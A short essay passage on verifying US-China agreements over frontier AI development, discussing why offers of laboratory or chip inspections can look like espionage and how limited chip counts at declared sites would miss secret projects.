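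The dialogue would disclose more if it led to inspections, but an offer of inspections can look like an attempt to spy. Khrushchev saw the Open Skies proposal that way, and American intelligence used the inspections in Iraq to listen to military communications. The suspicion would be stronger with AI because the country behind has more to gain from seeing inside the other's laboratories. Americans could see a Chinese offer of mutual inspections as a way to copy their methods. Chinese officials, who have seen American researchers use public purchasing records to recommend tighter chip controls, could see an American offer as a way to search for smuggled chips.

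A government can make its offer more believable by asking for less. For example, it could propose that inspectors from countries without frontier developers count chips at a few declared sites, which would give either side little to steal. But the inspections would miss undeclared sites, where a secret project would most likely be.
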